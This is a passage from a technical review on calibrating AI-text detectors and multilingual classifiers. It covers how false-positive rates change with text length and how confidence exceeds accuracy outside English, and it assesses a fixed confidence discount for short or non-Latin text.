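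At 10 tokens, Binoculars flags 29.4% of human texts, while log-likelihood flags only 1.0%. The mean Binoculars score of human texts is 0.899 at every length, but the scores vary more as texts get shorter, so more texts cross the threshold. The mean log-likelihood score of human texts falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because a language model has little context for predicting the first words of a text. The standard deviation of these scores also more than triples, from 0.42 to 1.37, but at 10 tokens the threshold of about −2.77 is 2.71 above the mean, or about two standard deviations, so the predicted false-positive rate is about 2.5%.

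Binoculars detects short machine-written texts better than log-likelihood does. Log-likelihood's threshold is so strict for short texts that it flags hardly anything. Even with a threshold fitted at 10 tokens, it catches just 3.7% of machine text, less than the 5% it would catch by flagging at random. Binoculars catches 10.5% at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200.

The results do not always fit the formula closely. Binoculars has more false positives at 100 tokens than at 50, which could not happen if noise simply grew steadily as texts got shorter. A possible reason is that few of the news articles reached 200 tokens, so news made up only 2.5% of the texts at that length but a third at the other lengths. Some of the apparent drift with length may come from this change in subject matter.

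The minimum-length formula is even less reliable on real scores, because it only works if the means and standard deviations stay the same at every length, and here they change. Fitted to log-likelihood at 200 tokens, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens as the length needed for an 80% catch rate. Fitted at 10 tokens, it gives about 6,000.

### Calibrating by length

The remedy in Janga and Zhan is to compare a text only with human texts of similar length. For each band of length, one collects m human texts and counts how many have a score at least as high as the new text's. The p-value is

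p = (1 + count)/(m + 1)

and the detector flags the text if p is at most α. With 999 human texts of 10 tokens, 39 of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 40/1,000, or 0.04, and a detector set to 5% flags the text. If the new text is in fact human and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance of a false flag is then at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. (Zhu and colleagues had already used separate thresholds for each band of length, as Janga and Zhan acknowledge.)

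Over 300 random splits, the mean false-positive rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length. A single split could miss the target rate by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction, or by about 4 points with only 100 human texts in a length band. The bands also have to be narrow, because using one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens gave Binoculars a false-positive rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

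The guarantee applies to the mixture of texts in the band, not to each kind of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that flagged about 5% of human texts overall flagged 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from the news. A band that mixes languages could hide similar differences between them.

The probability that a flagged text is machine-written depends partly on how common machine text is, so a p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean a 96% probability. At 10 tokens, Binoculars with a 5% false-positive rate detects 10.5% of machine text. If half of all texts are machine-written, about 68% of the texts it flags are machine-written. If only a tenth are, that falls to about 19%. Holding the false-positive rate steady across lengths is useful, but it doesn't give the calibrated confidence that a system would need to compare "ok" with a long comment.

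For that reason, Janga and Zhan add a rule for withholding verdicts. In each band, they measure the share of known machine texts that the detector catches at the band's threshold and compute a 95% confidence interval for it. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen floor, every text in the band gets the answer "insufficient evidence at this length". With a floor of 80%, the rule withheld all verdicts at all lengths. With a floor of 50%, it allowed verdicts only from Binoculars at 200 tokens. The false-positive guarantee still holds because the decision to withhold a verdict doesn't depend on the text's score.

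Using the upper end of the interval makes the rule lenient when data are scarce. If a team has just 10 machine texts in a band and the detector catches 3, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The upper end is above a floor of 50%, so the detector can report. A team with few examples in some language would therefore get verdicts because its estimate is so imprecise. The lower end would be safer in that case.

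### Overconfidence on short reviews

Unlike Janga and Zhan, Kelly and Smyth (2023) tested a classifier trained on labelled examples. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, they fine-tuned the BERT encoder to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. Errors were rarest in reviews of around 300 to 700 characters and more common in very short and very long reviews.

ECE can miss such a pattern because errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the earlier example of 900 English and 100 Thai comments. Kelly and Smyth therefore define a second measure, VECE, which sorts the answers into bins by length (or any other variable) instead of by confidence. For those comments, ECE is zero, but VECE by language would be 0.036. Kelly and Smyth prove that the gap between the two measures can be as large as 0.25 with two labels and approach 0.5 with more.

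On the real reviews, the raw classifier was overconfident at every length, and its ECE and VECE were both 1.93%. Kelly and Smyth then applied beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve from raw to corrected probabilities and ignores length. It lowered ECE to 1.73% and VECE to 0.37%, but the classifier was still overconfident on very short reviews.

The correction for length uses a small decision tree to split the reviews into at most four length bands, with cut points chosen from labelled data. Beta calibration then fits a separate curve in each band. VECE fell to 0.23% and ECE to 1.70%, and the classifier was less overconfident on short reviews.

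These gains are small, on a classifier that was right 98% of the time. The same method helped much more in another of their experiments, which predicted income from census records. Ordinary beta calibration left VECE by age at 9.59%, and calibration by age reduced it to 2.11%. Splitting on a variable helps when accuracy varies a lot with it and confidence doesn't change to match. On Yelp, accuracy didn't vary much with length, and the gap between accuracy and confidence wasn't large.

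Each band also had to contain at least a tenth of the labelled reviews. If one-word comments made up 2% of a forum's traffic, the tree would put them in a band with much longer comments, and "ok" would get a correction fitted mostly to those longer comments.

### Short text in other scripts

There is little evidence on text that is both short and non-Latin. The most direct study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), tested detectors of AI-written text on Kazakh in Cyrillic script. The human-written passages all predate ChatGPT, and nearly all have 120 to 320 words. Ozaman ran five English-trained detectors on these passages at the default threshold of 0.5, then cut some passages to their first 50 words and ran the detectors again.

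| Detector | Human text flagged, full length | Human text flagged, 50 words | Machine text flagged, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-2 output) | 11.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |

Shortening the text more than tripled Fakespot's false positives and removed most of TMR's. HC3 had no false positives, but only because it flagged nothing. All five detectors had English training data and scored the same passages, so we can't predict which way the score will move just from knowing that a text is short and in Cyrillic.

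Dampening scores towards 0.5 would not fix this, because it doesn't change the label. Fakespot would still flag the same 87.6%, but with less confidence. Raising the thresholds doesn't help much either. When Ozaman reset them for a 1% false-positive rate on Kazakh, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

Ozaman also trained detectors on Kazakh, which show that a classifier can learn to use length as evidence. A fine-tuned multilingual encoder, mDeBERTa, separated full-length human and machine passages almost perfectly. But at the default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-written at full length and 24.4% at 50 words. In its training data, 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, against 0.5% of the human ones, so a short text was more likely to be machine-written. When Ozaman added training texts from two Kazakh-built language models, one of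 which mostly wrote fewer than 120 words, the detector flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts.

Two changes lowered the false positive rate at 50 words in a version of mDeBERTa that had also been trained on Latin-script Kazakh. The first was to cut human training texts to the lengths of the machine texts and add short excerpts of both, which lowered the rate from 5.6% to 3.6% under a threshold set on full-length text. The second was to use a separate threshold for short texts, which lowered it to 1.3%. The separate threshold accounted for most of the reduction, since it gave 1.5% even without the changed training data. It also made the detector miss more machine text. With both changes, the detector caught 67.3% of machine excerpts at 50 words, down from 94.2%.

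Ozaman did not run the English-trained detectors on comparable English passages, so we can't tell how much of the change at 50 words comes from length alone and how much from length combined with Kazakh. About a third of the human passages he later checked were defective, for example cut off or apparently machine-translated. Also, 50 words is about ten times the length of the forum comments at issue.

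Published work on other languages is even less direct:

- Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, collected 472,097 social-media texts in 22 languages because research on detectors had concentrated on English and on longer texts. They found that detectors can learn from such texts without difficulty, but this concerns detectors trained on them and not English-trained ones.
- *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports that three multilingual detectors had the most trouble with texts written for Twitter, which are shorter. Across languages, they caught 72% of machine texts in Ukrainian, 75% in English and 82% in Hungarian. These are averages over all platforms, so they don't show whether shortness does more harm in Cyrillic.
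- *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin that its detector wrongly flagged non-native writers of English significantly more often than native ones only in texts under 300 words. The finding comes from the vendor and concerns English, but it is a case in which length and language background interact.

Toxicity researchers sometimes avoid the question of length by excluding short texts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) excluded comments of fewer than 15 characters because toxicity classifiers have known weaknesses on short text, then scored the rest with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. This cutoff also excludes toxic comments such as "Drop dead", which has nine characters. The same cutoff would exclude much more content in Japanese, where a whole birthday greeting can fit in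 nine characters.

Some short texts may not contain enough evidence for anyone to classify them. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) tested whether people could tell human from machine text in nine languages. Arabic tweets were among the harder cases, which the paper attributes to their length and mixture of four dialects. A better classifier could not recover the missing evidence, but it could report low confidence.

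## How far confidence exceeds accuracy outside English

There is much more research on texts of ordinary length than on very short ones. Since 2022, several teams have taken multilingual models trained for a task mainly in English and compared their confidence with their accuracy in other languages. Calibration error was higher than in English in almost every comparison, by a fraction of a point to 40 points. These figures don't apply to English-only encoders such as BERT.

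### The first studies

Ahuja and colleagues tested their English-tuned mBERT and XLM-R Large on four tasks: XNLI, XCOPA (which of two events is the cause or result of a third), MARC (how many stars an Amazon reviewer gave) and PAWS-X (whether two sentences mean the same thing). The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Task | Model | English | Mean of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
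| XNLI | XLM-R | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.1 (Swahili) |
| XNLI | mBERT | 5.4 | 12.3 | 45.2 (Thai) |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 14.5 | 20.1 | 29.3 (Swahili) |
| XCOPA | mBERT | 23.4 | 23.5 | 29.0 (Swahili) |
| MARC | XLM-R | 7.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 (Chinese) |
| MARC | mBERT | 9.4 | 11.1 | 17.3 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X | mBERT | 3.6 | 10.3 | 15.7 (Korean) |

XLM-R's average calibration error was 2 to 6 points higher outside English. On XCOPA, mBERT's error hardly changed, but the model was already badly calibrated on that task in English. Outside English, it chose the right event 54.5% of the time, while random guessing would get 50%.

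mBERT's ECE on the Thai part of XNLI is extreme, at 45%. XNLI has three labels, so random guessing is right a third of the time. If mBERT did no better than that in Thai, its average confidence was about 78%.

Results from label smoothing give some evidence that the models were overconfident, which the table alone doesn't show. Label smoothing trains a model to be less confident by setting the target for the right label at about 0.9 instead of 1. It cut XLM-R's average calibration error on XNLI outside English from 13.3% to 6.9%, which suggests that much of that error was overconfidence.

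Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found larger errors in a different task, locating the answer to a question in a given passage. They fine-tuned five models on English questions and tested them on 1,190 questions that translators had put into 11 other languages. Because this task has no fixed list of labels, they took each model's 10 or 20 best candidate answers, rescaled the scores to sum to one, and used the top answer's share as the model's confidence.

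Averaged over the five models, expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in the other languages. The share of wrong answers was also higher in the other languages, at 56% compared with 33% in English. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly, so some answers counted as wrong may have been acceptable but had an extra word, and the true calibration error may be smaller.

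### Distance from English

Ahuja and colleagues put numbers on the three properties of a language that went with lower calibration errors in XLM-R:

- the logarithm of the number of tokens in the language's pretraining data
- how similar its grammar is to that of English, according to a linguistic database called URIEL
- the word pieces it has in common with English, as a share of all the pieces that either language uses

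If English uses 30,000 pieces, Swahili uses 20,000, and 10,000 are shared, the two languages use 40,000 different pieces in total and the overlap is 10,000/40,000, or 0.25.

For XLM-R on XNLI, the correlations with expected calibration error (ECE) were −0.80 for data, −0.88 for grammar and −0.85 for word pieces. On MARC, which covers only six widely spoken languages, they were between −0.27 and −0.46. For mBERT on XNLI, they were about −0.4 with Thai included and between −0.78 and −0.88 without it. None of the three properties would have predicted how poorly calibrated mBERT was in Thai, where a warning would have been most useful.

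Yang and colleagues also found that, in question answering, expected calibration error tended to be higher for languages grammatically further from English and lower for languages with a larger share of the pretraining data. Across their five models, the correlation with calibration error ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 for grammatical distance and from −0.31 to −0.72 for data share.

In *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022) used a different measure of distance, based on how hard English speakers find a language to learn. They tested mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R on six tasks, from labelling parts of speech to extracting events from news, in seven languages besides English. Errors were generally lower in languages closer to English. They did not calculate a correlation because linguists have no agreed way to quantify the distance between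 languages.

The effect of model size is less clear. Jiang and colleagues found that larger models were usually better calibrated. Yang and colleagues drew the same conclusion, but in their own results for XLM-R on the translated questions, the large version was worse calibrated than the base version, with an ECE of 21.6% compared with 12.4%.

### Reusing a temperature fitted on English

Temperatures fitted on English transfer better on average than Šuppa and Kopčan suggest. They cite all three studies as support for saying that multilingual models are miscalibrated outside English and that English temperatures transfer poorly. On XNLI, an English temperature cut XLM-R's calibration error in other languages from 13.3% to 6.7%, compared with 5.4% for a temperature fitted on each language's own examples. In question answering, an English temperature cut mBERT's average calibration error from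 16.4% to 6.3%, compared with 5.9% for one fitted on seven languages together. Jiang and colleagues also report that temperature scaling generalizes well to distant languages, although it worked less well on their more complex tasks, such as identifying names.

mBERT's highest calibration error on XNLI fell from 45.2% to 37.3% with a temperature fitted on English, and was still 29.8% with a separate temperature for each language. Further fine-tuning on 2,500 examples in each language reduced it to 4.3%. This is what one would expect if mBERT could barely do the task in Thai, because a temperature changes only the model's confidence, while further training can also correct some of its answers.

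Further training can lower accuracy when examples are scarce. XCOPA offers only 100 examples per language, and training XLM-R on them cut its average calibration error from 20.1% to 8.9% but also cut its accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%. In such cases, Ahuja and colleagues recommend fitting only a temperature to a model trained with label smoothing, since a single number is less likely to overfit than a whole network.

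Yang and colleagues trained mBERT on about 60,000 questions, either all in English or spread over six languages using machine translation. The multilingual set lowered the average calibration error from 12.2% to 5.6% but raised the error in English from 3.7% to 10.5%. For mT5, which generates its answers as text, the average error fell only from 23.3% to 21.0%.

### Twenty-five decision models

Most of the models in these studies are small and old by current standards. Du and colleagues tested 25 of the top 27 open-weight decision models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are entirely in English. These models have 26 to 57 billion parameters and are based on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.8, or on a combination of Gemma and Qwen models.

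The study by Du and colleagues covers 17 kinds of task in English and 13 other languages. To compare languages, they used only parallel items, 1,880 in English and 23,746 translated or matching ones. They defined each language's gap as its change in confidence from English minus its change in accuracy, so a positive gap means more overconfidence than in English. In Arabic, for example, accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English and confidence was 1.8 points lower, so the gap was 2.3 points.

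| Language | Script | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) | Gap (points) | Accuracy above English threshold | Coverage at own 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Thai | Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% | 71% |
| Arabic | Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% | 72% |
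| Vietnamese | Latin | −2.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 | 93.3% | 74% |
| Indonesian | Latin | −2.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 | 93.4% | 78% |
| Chinese | Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% | 72% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 | 93.4% | 81% |
| French | Latin | −1.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 93.5% | 80% |
| Spanish | Latin | −1.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 93.4% | 78% |
| German | Latin | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Malay | Latin | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% | 79% |
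| Mean | | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% | 73% |

Every model lost accuracy in every language. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. Accuracy fell more than confidence in 301 of the 325 pairs of model and language, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference between the two drops is 1.2 to 2.2 points.

This effect is small compared with the differences between models. On the English items, mean overconfidence was 0.4 points, but individual models ranged from 6.4 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. A model that is underconfident in English may become better calibrated as its confidence rises relative to its accuracy. Turion-JEV-31B was 5.3 points underconfident in English over all items and still 3.4 points underconfident in Thai, so lowering its confidence in Thai would worsen its calibration. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic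 Readability Assessment* (2026) also found low confidence outside English when language models rated their own certainty in words or numbers.

### What a small gap does to a threshold

The English threshold let through twice the share of errors in Tamil as in English, even though confidence exceeded accuracy by only two or three points. This is partly because AUROC was lower in Tamil. Mean AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to 0.867 in the other languages, with drops of about 0.03 in Hindi, Spanish and Chinese. The drop in Spanish is surprising because its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

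A stricter threshold can bring the error rate back to 5%, at a cost. Out of 1,000 Tamil questions, the English threshold accepts about 800, of which 80 are wrong. A threshold set for 95% accuracy in Tamil accepts only 600, of which 30 are wrong. The system therefore sends another 200 questions to a human to avoid 50 errors, and 150 of those 200 answers were right. (These counts use averages over the 25 models.)

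### Tasks

These models would perform quite differently for the help desk and the forum from the first section. On SIB-200, a benchmark for classifying sentences by topic, accuracy outside English fell by 0.1 points and the gap was 0.1, so a router that sorts complaints by topic might need no correction. On RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark, accuracy fell by 6.1 points and the gap was 4.7.

XNLI had the largest fall in accuracy, 9.8 points, and the largest gap, 5.9. This gap is close to the 6-point rise in XLM-R's ECE on XNLI in 2022, although the two measures and sets of languages differ. XNLI has been a standard test in this field, so readers who know only its results will probably expect larger errors than most other tasks produce.

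On reasoning tasks, the models lost 1.4 points of both accuracy and confidence, so there was no gap. They lost about 5 points at recognizing what a user wants from a command, such as a request to turn on the lights, and the gap there was 2.3 points. These commands are the closest thing in the study to very short text, but Du and colleagues did not break the results down by length.

Averages over languages hide some large drops in accuracy on toxicity tasks. On the human translations of RTP-LX, accuracy fell by 20 points in Thai and 37 in Swahili. The task was hard even in English, where the models were right on only 57% of items. Across all safety tasks, the gap in Swahili was 11.6 points, the largest for any language and task category.

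### The base model

The base model largely determines how much accuracy a fine-tuned decision model loses in a given language. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Two models from the same developer differed in the same way. Jeffan-27B-1211, built on Qwen3.8, lost 15.0 points, and Jeffan-31B-1710, built on Gemma 4, lost 3.0.

Those eight models account for much of the high average gap for Tamil. Their mean gap on Tamil was 5.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the models based on Gemma 4. A single risk level for Tamil therefore can't be applied to every classifier.

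The base model is a weaker guide to the gap between confidence and accuracy than to the loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues found that, across the 325 pairs, language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, the base model for 34%, and differences between models on the same base for 3%. For the gap, the shares were 42%, 20% and 22%. For example, Jeffan-27B-1211 and d3-ultra, both based on Qwen3.8, lost similar amounts of accuracy in Tamil (15.0 and 16.1 points), but their gaps were 2.8 and 10.9 points, so a dampening factor fitted on one would be badly wrong for the other.

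The Decision Index leaderboard would not have helped much in choosing between the models. Jeffan-31B-1710 ranked 17th on it, but had the highest accuracy over the 14 languages, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.1 points.

### What fine-tuning changes

To separate the effect of the base model from that of later training, Du and colleagues tested the three base models without fine-tuning, then ran 81 fine-tunes of their own. Most of these used 24,000 examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

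Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English (0.2 points more) but 2.8 points less accurate, a gap of 3.0 points. Fine-tuning on English examples reduced the gap to 2.1 points, and fine-tuning on English and all 13 other languages reduced it to 1.1. Only the second reduction, from 3.0 to 1.1, is clearly larger than the 1 point that Du and colleagues treat as noise. Accuracy remained about 3 points lower in other languages throughout, so the gap narrowed because Gemma 4 became less confident in them relative to English.

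Šuppa and Kopčan, however, cite a study in which instruction tuning mainly on English raised confidence in languages with little training data without raising accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the models and training data were different, but together they show that one can't assume fine-tuning will improve or worsen calibration without measuring it.

Label smoothing, which had worked well on the older encoders, did not help. The gap was 1.8 points with it and 1.1 without, a difference within the noise.

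Accuracy was harder to repair in a language the model handled poorly. Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil before fine-tuning and 19.6 after fine-tuning on English. Swapping 2,000 of the English examples for Tamil ones cut the loss to 13.9 points, and swapping 8,000 cut it to 11.9. Which tasks the Tamil examples came from made little difference. Training all the weights was no better than using LoRA at any setting tested.

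Other developers have reduced the loss further. The two published models built on Qwen3.5 lost an average of 4.6 points in Tamil, compared with 16.3 for their base model. Du and colleagues only reduced the loss on that base to 9.6 points, even with 288,000 examples. The developers of the two published models have not disclosed their exact training data.

English examples can improve a model's performance on the same task in Tamil, but not reliably. Adding English arithmetic problems raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil ones from 56% to 84%. Adding English search results labelled by relevance lowered Tamil accuracy on that task from 94% to 67%, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Adding English toxicity examples did not help in either language, so a forum can't expect to fix its Tamil moderation by collecting more English comments.

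### Translated test items

A team without labelled Tamil comments might be tempted to have a language model translate its English ones and measure calibration on the result. The measured loss would then probably be too small. Across the whole study, the source of the translation made a large difference:

| Source of item | Share of items | Accuracy (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation or original | 64% | −4.1 | +1.9 |
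| Machine translation by benchmark authors | 15% | −5.3 | +3.0 |
| Translation by a language model (GPT-6 Astra) | 21% | −0.6 | −0.1 |

These rows cover different tasks and languages, so Du and colleagues also ran a direct comparison. They had the same model translate items from XNLI and Belebele (a reading test) that already had human translations. The decision models did better on the model's translation than on the human one in all 23 benchmark-language pairs, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Mean accuracy on XNLI was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the model's translations and 81.2% on the human ones.

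On the Vietnamese version of XNLI, the decision models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 8.2 points on human translations and 2.4 points on machine translations. A dampening factor fitted on the machine translations would remove less than a third of the excess on the human translations.

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations are easier for the classifiers because they stay closer to the English source. Some human translations may also have changed an item's meaning, so that its original label no longer fits and a correct classification is counted as an error. Real users don't write translated English, so neither kind of translation is a perfect substitute for their comments. The comparison also used only one translating model and two benchmarks.

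### Repairs with a few hundred labels

With 50 labelled items in a language, a threshold aimed at 95% accuracy reached 93.7% on new items, averaged over the 13 languages. With 200 labels it reached 94.7%, and with 500 it reached 94.9%. The results varied little between languages, and even in Tamil 200 labels gave 94.5%. These are averages over 200 random draws, so a team with a single sample of 50 could do noticeably worse. (Conformal prediction is a more formal way to choose such thresholds.)

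Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling. For each model and language, they compared a temperature fitted on up to 500 labelled items in that language with one fitted on 500 English items. The table gives the ECE outside English, in percent.

| Base (number of models) | Uncorrected | English temperature | 50 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (13) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
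| Qwen3.8 (8) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 4.8 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Combined models (2) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| All 25 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Across all 25 models, 500 labels per language lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, while the English temperature lowered it only to 3.8%. The English temperature also overcorrected, taking the models from 2.7 points overconfident outside English to 2.1 points underconfident.

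But the two Qwen3.5 models strongly influence that average. For the 21 models on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, the English temperature worked about as well as one fitted on 100 labels in the language itself, and better than one fitted on 50. A team with fewer than 100 Thai labels would therefore do well to start from its English temperature, as long as it checks that its model is not one of the exceptions. For the Qwen3.5 models, any single temperature made the ECE worse. One possible reason is that fitting minimizes log loss, which heavily penalizes very confident errors, so a few of them may lead to a temperature that lowers the other scores too much.

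These ECE figures are hard to compare between languages. By the same measure, the uncorrected models had a higher ECE in English (5.2%) than in the other languages (4.1%). This measure pools all the tasks in the same bins, so overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. When Du and colleagues calculated the ECE for each task separately and averaged the results, it was 7.2% in English and 9.8% in Thai.

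### Script as a predictor

The fixed discount from the first section lowers confidence for non-Latin text. In the decision-model study, the gap averages about 2.0 points over the six languages in non-Latin scripts and 1.3 over the seven in Latin script. (These averages and the other calculations below are calculated from the published table; Du and colleagues don't report them.) The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the differences within each group. The gap ranges from 1.2 points for Chinese to 2.7 for Tamil and Thai among the non-Latin languages, and from 0.3 for Malay to 3.5 for Swahili, the largest of all, among the Latin ones. Whether a language uses the Latin script accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the gap between the 13 languages.

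The older question-answering results are similar. Mean ECE was 19.3% for the six languages in non-Latin scripts and 16.5% for the five Latin-script languages other than English. Chinese, at 14.0%, was as well calibrated as Spanish, while Vietnamese, at 20.2%, was worse than Russian.

The loss of accuracy predicts the gap much better, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 13 languages, although part of that correlation is automatic because the gap is calculated from the change in accuracy. Measuring the loss also requires labelled data, and a team with labels can measure overconfidence directly. Without labels, the amount of pretraining data in a language is probably a better guide than its script. Script is likely to matter more for an English-only encoder, since it affects how much of the text the tokenizer preserves, but none of these studies tested one.

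The size of the fixed discount is also a problem. With a λ of 0.6 and a neutral point of 0.5, a score of 0.90 drops 16 points to 0.74. If the classifier is calibrated in English and has the average non-Latin gap of 2 points, the score should be 0.88, which corresponds to a λ of 0.95. The gap of 11.6 points for safety tasks in Swahili would justify a λ of 0.71, much closer to the rule's value, but the rule applies only to the shortest Swahili comments.

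## When confidence outside English is already low

The fixed discount assumes that a classifier's confidence is too high outside English. Some classifiers already give much lower confidence there, and lowering it again mostly sends correct answers to a person. The best evidence for this objection comes from *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial decision models on requests to a digital assistant.

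One of the requests is "hey siri what's the time", which is "hey siri saa ngapi" in Swahili and "heh siri jam pira" in Javanese. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna picks the right intent from 59 options in all three languages, but its confidence is 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, the system handles the English request and sends the other two to a person.

The fixed discount would lower those two scores further. Swahili and Javanese use the Latin alphabet, but the discount still applies because their versions have four words and the rule covers text with fewer than five. The English version has five words, so it isn't discounted. With 59 options, the neutral point is 1/59, or about 0.017, so a λ of 0.6 lowers the Swahili score to 0.32 and the Javanese score to 0.19. Even a score of 1.0 would become 0.61, so no discounted request could clear the threshold.

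### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset in English with 50 translations. They sent every version of each request to gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, keeping the question and the options in English. They fixed the sample, the models, the threshold of 0.9 and the main measure in a written plan before sending any requests, so they could not pick a measure to suit the results.

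The main measure uses only requests that a model gets right in both English and the other language. Suppose there are 600 of these for Swahili, and the model's confidence clears the threshold on 450 of them in English and 300 in Swahili. The shares are 75% and 50%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. Yao and colleagues averaged this gap over the 50 versions.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
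|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Largest gap (points) | 37 (Javanese) | 39 (Tamil) | 23 (Amharic) |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

The gap favoured English in all 50 versions on all three models. Answers that cleared the threshold were rarely wrong in any language.

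On gpt-6-luna, accuracy in Japanese was 78%, the same as in English, and coverage was 57%. The fixed discount for non-Latin script would send all of the covered requests to a person, which adds 570 requests to review for every 1,000 in Japanese. The model would have answered at least 520 of those correctly, because its selective error was never above 8.1%. Javanese had the lowest coverage and the highest selective error, but the script part of the rule would not apply to it because the text is in Latin script.

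### Why calibration error can miss the gap

ECE compares confidence with accuracy within one language, so it can be perfect in two languages that a threshold treats very differently. Take 100 requests in each of two languages:

- In English, 80 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 76 of them are right. The other 20 have a confidence of 0.60 and 12 are right.
- In the other language, 40 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 38 are right. The other 60 have a confidence of 0.60 and 36 are right.

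Confidence equals accuracy in every bin, so the ECE is zero in both languages. A threshold of 0.9 gives a selective error of 5% in both, but coverage is 80% in English and 40% in the other language. For every 100 inputs in the other language, a discount that pushed the 0.95 scores below 0.9 would send 40 more answers to a person to catch 2 errors.

Results for gpt-6-luna look much like this. Its ECE in each language was within 1.8 points of its English ECE, but its coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. For the other two models, ECE was detectably higher than in English in only one and six languages, while coverage was detectably lower in 44 and 47.

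The share of requests that are right but go to a person follows from three quantities:

right but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, this is 66% − 36% × 0.942, or 32%. In English it is 22%.

The invented example also shows that a confidence gap between languages on correctly answered requests doesn't prove underconfidence. The model is perfectly calibrated in both languages, yet 86% of its correct answers clear the threshold in English and only 51% do in the other language. Calibration can require lower confidence in a language where the model gets more answers wrong.

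### Confidence can fall and still be too high

Du and colleagues found that confidence fell outside English, but only about half as much as accuracy, so overconfidence grew. That finding need not contradict these results, because whether to dampen confidence depends on whether accuracy or confidence falls further.

Suppose a two-label classifier has 90% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90 in English, and 80% accuracy in another language. The table shows three possible outcomes, with a neutral point of 0.5.

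| Mean confidence in the other language | Confidence minus accuracy | λ that corrects the mean | After the fixed discount (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | +6 points | 0.83 | 0.72 (8 points too low) |
| 0.80 | 0 points | 1 | 0.68 (12 points too low) |
| 0.74 | −6 points | 1.25 | 0.64 (16 points too low) |

Confidence is lower than in English in every row, but dampening is appropriate only in the first. In the last row, the score has to move away from the neutral point, and no λ between 0 and 1 can move it in that direction.

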